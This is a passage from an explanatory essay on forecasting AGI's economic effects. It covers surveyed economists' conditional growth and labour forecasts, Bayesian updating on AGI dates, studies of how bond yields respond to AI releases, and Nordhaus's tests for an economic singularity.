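- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can cut years of research to months or days.

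The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms have adopted it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then made forecasts under each scenario and without assuming any of them. The rapid scenario is close to AGI, but its AI can't perform every task.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US economic growth from 2045 to 2049.

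| Group | No scenario assumed | Rapid scenario | Median 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

In the rapid scenario, economists also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. Unemployment would be only 6%, because most people who lose their jobs would stop looking for work.

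Korinek and Suh's 18% is about five times the economists' figure. Part of the gap comes from the difference between most tasks and all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the economists' other reasons for expecting slower growth. They expect firms to take decades to adopt AI, as happened with electricity, and shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. Korinek and Suh's baseline includes none of these.

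The surveyed economists also expect government support for retraining to raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030. They expect an increase of half a percentage point when no scenario is assumed and a full point in the rapid scenario. A policy's value can therefore depend on AI progress even when the decision to adopt it can't be delayed.

### Testing the weighting method on the survey

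The survey allows a check on the weighting method because respondents made forecasts both with and without a scenario. The table weights the economists' median forecasts for 2050 by the average probability they gave each scenario. Most of the inputs come from Karger and colleagues, and the labour-force figure for the moderate scenario comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

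| Forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 5% | 8.3% | 15% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 25% | 44.7% | 62% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

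The first three rows match closely and the last two roughly. They needn't match exactly, because the method applies to one person's average expectations, while the table uses medians across many people. They agree partly because the survey team asked respondents to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other.

The scenarios explain little of the spread in the survey's forecasts. Karger and colleagues split the variance, a measure of that spread, into a part between scenarios and a part within them. Only 5.2% lies between scenarios, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They conclude that forecasters disagree mainly about what AI will do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

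A rough calculation for growth up to 2030 shows how the share can be so small. Economists expect 3.3% growth in the rapid scenario, which leaves about 2.4% for the other two combined. With a 14% chance of the rapid scenario, the variance between them is

$$0.14 \times 0.86 \times (3.3-2.4)^2 \approx 0.10$$

When no scenario is assumed, the economists' pooled forecasts have a 10th percentile of about 0.7% and a 90th percentile of about 4.6%. If the forecasts are normally distributed, their total variance is about 2.2, so the scenarios account for roughly 5% of it.

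This is partly due to how the survey divides up the future. A scenario with a 14% chance can't add much to the spread between scenarios unless its results are extreme, and the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one case. Respondents may also have imagined quite different worlds when they read the description of rapid progress. Still, the finding shows a weakness in the wage example, where each scenario produces exactly one wage for a given amount of capital, so all the spread is between scenarios. Once the date of AGI is known, the example makes the future look far more certain than it is. A forecaster should run several conditional models for each date, including some with slow adoption.

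A survey's conditional forecasts also measure something slightly different from a model's. A user of Korinek and Suh's model can change the date AGI arrives and hold everything else fixed, but economists who imagine rapid AI progress may also imagine more investment, different laws and a different world economy. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, and they warn that the two scenarios probably differ in more than AI. The figure may therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of AI alone.

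The 69 economists who completed the survey do not represent the whole profession. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues correct for experience and region, which makes the growth forecasts slightly more cautious and the labour-force forecasts more extreme.

A forecaster who thinks the 14% probability of rapid progress is too low, given how fast AI has improved since February 2026, can change the probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts. With 10% on slow progress, 40% on moderate and 50% on rapid, labour's expected share of output in 2050 falls from 50.1% to 47.7%. If the forecaster also thinks rapid progress would lead to full automation, they can replace the economists' 45% for the rapid scenario with the 18% that Korinek and Suh's model gives when capital stays fixed.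 The expected share then falls to about 34%. This second change lowers the forecast by another 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points from more than tripling the probability of rapid progress.

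## Using early economic signs to judge the date

A forecaster who weights several AGI dates needs a probability for each. A conditional model, which takes the date as given, can help set these probabilities. If the model implies that some sign would be visible today if AGI were five years away, and that sign is absent, then AGI in five years becomes less likely. The sign may be in production, such as a fall in labour's share of income as machines take over tasks, or in a price that depends on investors' expectations, such as the interest rate on long-term bonds.

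Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Start with the probability of a date, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if that date were right, and divide by how likely the evidence was overall:

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 25% chance and then sees that interest rates are low. Rates would be low only 5% of the time if investors expected AGI that soon, but 95% of the time if they didn't, whether or not AGI was coming.

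| Chance that investors would see AGI coming | Probability of AGI in five years, after seeing low rates |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% |

In every row, low interest rates almost rule out the possibility that AGI is five years away and investors know it. How strongly low rates count against AGI being five years away depends on how likely investors would be to know.

### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

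The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) in an online post in January 2023. They expanded the post later that year into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up. People who expect humanity to die out also have little reason to save, so that expectation raises rates too.

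The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ the discount rate, $\eta$ risk aversion and $g$ the growth rate of consumption. A yearly chance of extinction adds to $\rho$, so investors who feared a 5% chance each year would demand about five points more interest.

The household in Korinek and Suh's model already follows this rule when it decides how much to save. With their discount rate of 4% and risk aversion of 2, the rule gives an interest rate of 8% when consumption grows by 2% a year, and 40% when it grows by 18%, their long-run rate after AGI. If AGI arrives in year 5 and growth jumps at once, the average rate over ten years is

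$$\frac{5 \times 8\% + 5 \times 40\%}{10} = 24\%$$

If AGI arrives in year 20 instead, the ten-year rate stays at 8% but the thirty-year rate rises to about 19%. Comparing rates on bonds of different lengths could therefore show roughly when investors expect growth to take off. The calculation is crude because growth in the model rises gradually, starting before full automation.

It also assumes that investors are certain. If they aren't, a bond's price is an average of its values in each possible future. A promise of 100 dollars in ten years is worth 45 dollars today at 8% interest and 9 dollars at 24%. If the two rates are equally likely, it is worth 27 dollars, which corresponds to a rate of 13%, well below the midpoint of 16%.

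| Chance investors give to AGI in year 5 | Ten-year rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 13.1% |
| 100% | 24.0% |

Ten-year interest rates are a good test of whether investors are confident that AGI is near, but not of whether they give it a one-in-ten chance.

### The evidence that rates follow growth

Chow and colleagues measure real interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so they don't have to guess how much inflation was expected by investors. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compare real rates with professional forecasts of growth from 89 countries. When expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by 0.2 to 1 point, or about half a point on average.

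In the comparisons of changes, however, growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out noisy data from volatile periods. Applying their result to a jump of 16 percentage points therefore goes far beyond what they measured.

The evidence on extinction is thinner because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues write in the post that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but their paper describes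 several of the studies as finding that they saved more.

The paper's benchmark uses a discount rate of 1% and risk aversion of 1, so growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. The paper assumes that transformative AI that does what people want would raise growth to 30%, which gives a real rate of 31%. Actual rates were far below 31%. The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%.

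The post concludes that market prices were decisively inconsistent with transformative AI arriving within ten years and implied little chance of it even within 30 to 50. Either those prices were right, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that interest rates would rise. The post estimates that the mispricing in US Treasury bonds alone would then be $1 trillion or more.

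### Reading changes instead of levels

GeekWire's *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation* (2026) reports that the real yield on inflation-linked Treasuries was about 2% in May 2026. Korinek and Suh's values give 8% even without AGI, and under those values a 2% yield would mean that investors expect consumption to shrink by 1% a year. A calibration that is six percentage points off in ordinary times can't be used to infer an AGI date from the level of the yield. Changes in the yield are more informative because a constant error cancels out.

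Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, find that the natural rate of interest has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. They measure it from bond prices as the average short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead.

In Korinek and Suh's calibration, AGI in year 5 raises the short-term rate in those years from 8% to 40%, so one extra point corresponds to investors seeing about a 3% chance of AGI. If rates instead rise by only half a point for each point of growth, as in Chow and colleagues' data, one extra point corresponds to about a 12% chance. Both figures assume that expectations of AGI caused the whole rise, but most of it happened between 2021 and 2023, when investors had many other concerns.

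### What bonds do when a new AI model comes out

Watching interest rates around AI news is one way to separate AI's effect on them from other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to the end of 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

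Long-term Treasury yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days on either side, it would occur 13% of the time, so the evidence from the longer window is weak.

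Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The fall in yields is concentrated in the 17 releases that were good news for AI progress, where it is statistically significant over both windows. Yields didn't rise after the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news, because on average they slightly raised forecasters' confidence in human-level AI before 2040.

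If the Ramsey rule holds, each release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Over 30 releases, the reductions in growth would total about 1.5 points, which would cancel most of ordinary growth. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and doubt the simple model. They still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because something about the releases moves a market with no direct connection to AI.

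Some of Andrews and Farboodi's other results make it harder to dismiss alternative explanations, such as unrelated news in the same weeks. The S&P 500, the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia and the volume of Treasury trading show no lasting unusual movement around the releases. It would be odd for AI news to move government bonds for six weeks but have no lasting effect on Nvidia's shares. On the other hand, yields still fall when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three dates or control for economic surprises and market volatility.

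Christensen and Rudebusch use a much narrower window, from the day before each release to the day after. Over 26 releases, their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This is in the same direction as the larger fall, but averages only about 0.01 points per release. They took their dates from Andrews and Farboodi, so their sample of AI news is not independent. Still, the difference suggests that most of the larger fall happens outside those three days, when other news is more likely to interfere.

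Neither study explains why rates have risen since 2020. Government budget news accounts for about a fifth of the increase and Federal Reserve news accounts for none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

For judging AGI dates, the direction in which yields respond to AI news matters more than the size of the response. If news of faster AI lowers yields, low yields don't show that investors have dismissed AGI. Suppose the forecaster in the first example now thinks that rates would stay low half the time even if investors expected AGI in five years. Low rates then reduce the 25% probability only to 15%, however well informed investors are.

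### When the gains go to a few people

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone's consumption grows together. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario with fixed capital, wages fall from 1.40 to 0.50. A worker who lived on that wage and foresaw the fall would want to save heavily. Under the rule, this worker would accept a return of about −16% a year over ten years, while the owners of machines would want to borrow at rates above 20%. Bond yields would depend on which group sets the price.

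Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so interest rates would reflect the views of people who expect to gain. They add that growth of 30% a year couldn't happen without benefits across the whole economy.

That reply assumes that wealthy people set the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which wealthy people mostly hold riskier assets. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI. In that model, households compete for wealth because it determines how much AI labour they will control.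 The two models thus predict opposite changes in interest rates, based on different but reasonable accounts of who gains from AI.

Yields could also fall because AI makes rich people richer and they save more of their income. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose another reason, which is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports a further complication: yields fall around releases of models whose weights companies keep private, but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

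Even growth that everyone shares might not raise interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', they have no reason to save less when everyone gets richer at the same pace. They also have no reason to save less if AI keeps inventing things worth buying, so that an extra dollar is as useful in a rich future as it is today. Chow and colleagues concede both cases, but point out that expected extinction would still raise rates.

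### Whether investors know, and whether they can act

The bond market may be wrong about AI. Chow and colleagues start from the view that markets usually combine information well, and they present interest rates as one model among several, to use alongside detailed forecasts of the technology. They were writing before GPT-4 came out, and investors have had far more reason to think about AI since then. Yet in March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

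An investor who expects AGI may still not want to bet on rising interest rates. If ten-year rates go from 2% to 6%, a ten-year bond that pays only at the end loses about a third of its price, and anyone who bet against it makes a large profit. But the profit arrives only when other investors change their minds, and until then the bet ties up money and may lose it. If they change their minds a month before AGI, the investor has only a month to spend the profit before money matters much less, or not at all. People who expect extinction have even less reason to wait for a payout.

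This weakens the inference most for the shortest and most extreme scenarios. It matters less for an investor who expects growth to climb over a decade, because they would have time to collect and spend their gains.

Share prices have all of these problems and others. A high price for Nvidia reflects only the futures in which AI goes well and Nvidia keeps the profits, and faster growth raises the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits. Companies' spending on AI is a more direct sign of what they believe. They spend about a thirtieth of what the planner in *GATE* would spend if full automation were known to be coming.

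### Other forces on interest rates

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting AGI. Technology companies borrow to build data centres, and this extra borrowing pushes rates up. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* reports that these companies have issued more than 300 billion dollars of bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to increasing the supply of long-term Treasuries by more than 10%. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) finds that weaker housing investment has offset the pressure from data centres for now.

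Central bankers also disagree about the direction of interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, its chair, expects AI to hold down prices, which would allow lower rates.

Chow and colleagues reply that a growth explosion would affect interest rates far more than anything else. This is convincing if investors are sure that AGI will arrive in five years, because the calibration then adds 16 percentage points to the ten-year rate. The reply doesn't work if they see a 10% chance, which adds less than one point. An ordinary change in government borrowing or the age of the population might add about as much.

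### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some signs don't depend on what investors believe. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021) looked in economic statistics for such signs of a singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply.

The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, firms use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, and growth depends increasingly on the fastest-improving part of the economy. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share falls, and the slowest-improving parts hold growth back.

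If a singularity were approaching, productivity should grow faster every decade and capital's share of income should climb towards 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of Nordhaus's paper, reports that productivity growth was slowing instead. Nordhaus concluded from all his tests together that a singularity was not near, which the summary interprets as not before 2100.

Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, and some of the signs have since moved the other way. A 2026 Reuters column describes a long-term productivity surge and a falling share of income for workers. Horwich is more cautious, noting that gains from new technologies meet frictions and take time, and that AI hasn't yet visibly lowered inflation. Computing has become more expensive. Asia Business Daily cites a 17-fold rise in the price of memory chips in a year, and US prices for software and computer accessories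 were up 14% in April. A shortage caused by heavy demand doesn't mean technical progress has ended, but for now prices aren't falling as Nordhaus's mechanism requires.

The direction of these signs is little help in judging the date without their speed, which a conditional model can predict. With capital fixed, labour's share in Korinek and Suh's model falls from 66% to 46% in a little over a year if AGI is 5 years away, and in just under five years if it is 20 years away. That is about 17 points a year in the first case and 4 in the second. Saving would slow the decline, but even 4 points a year would stand out in national statistics, where economists normally argue over much smaller movements, and a fall of half a point a year would fit neither scenario.

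Economic statistics that show no effect from AI would fit an economy in which automation starts late. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, automation is steady from the first day, but in *GATE* it cannot start until training runs are larger. If training compute grows tenfold a year, automation in *GATE* starts in mid-2027 and finishes in 2033. On that path, labour's share of income would show no trace of AI in 2026, only seven years before AGI. If the statistics show no effect, a forecaster who expects steady automation should therefore lower the probability of AGI in 2033 a great deal, while one who expects *GATE*'s late start should hardly lower it at all.
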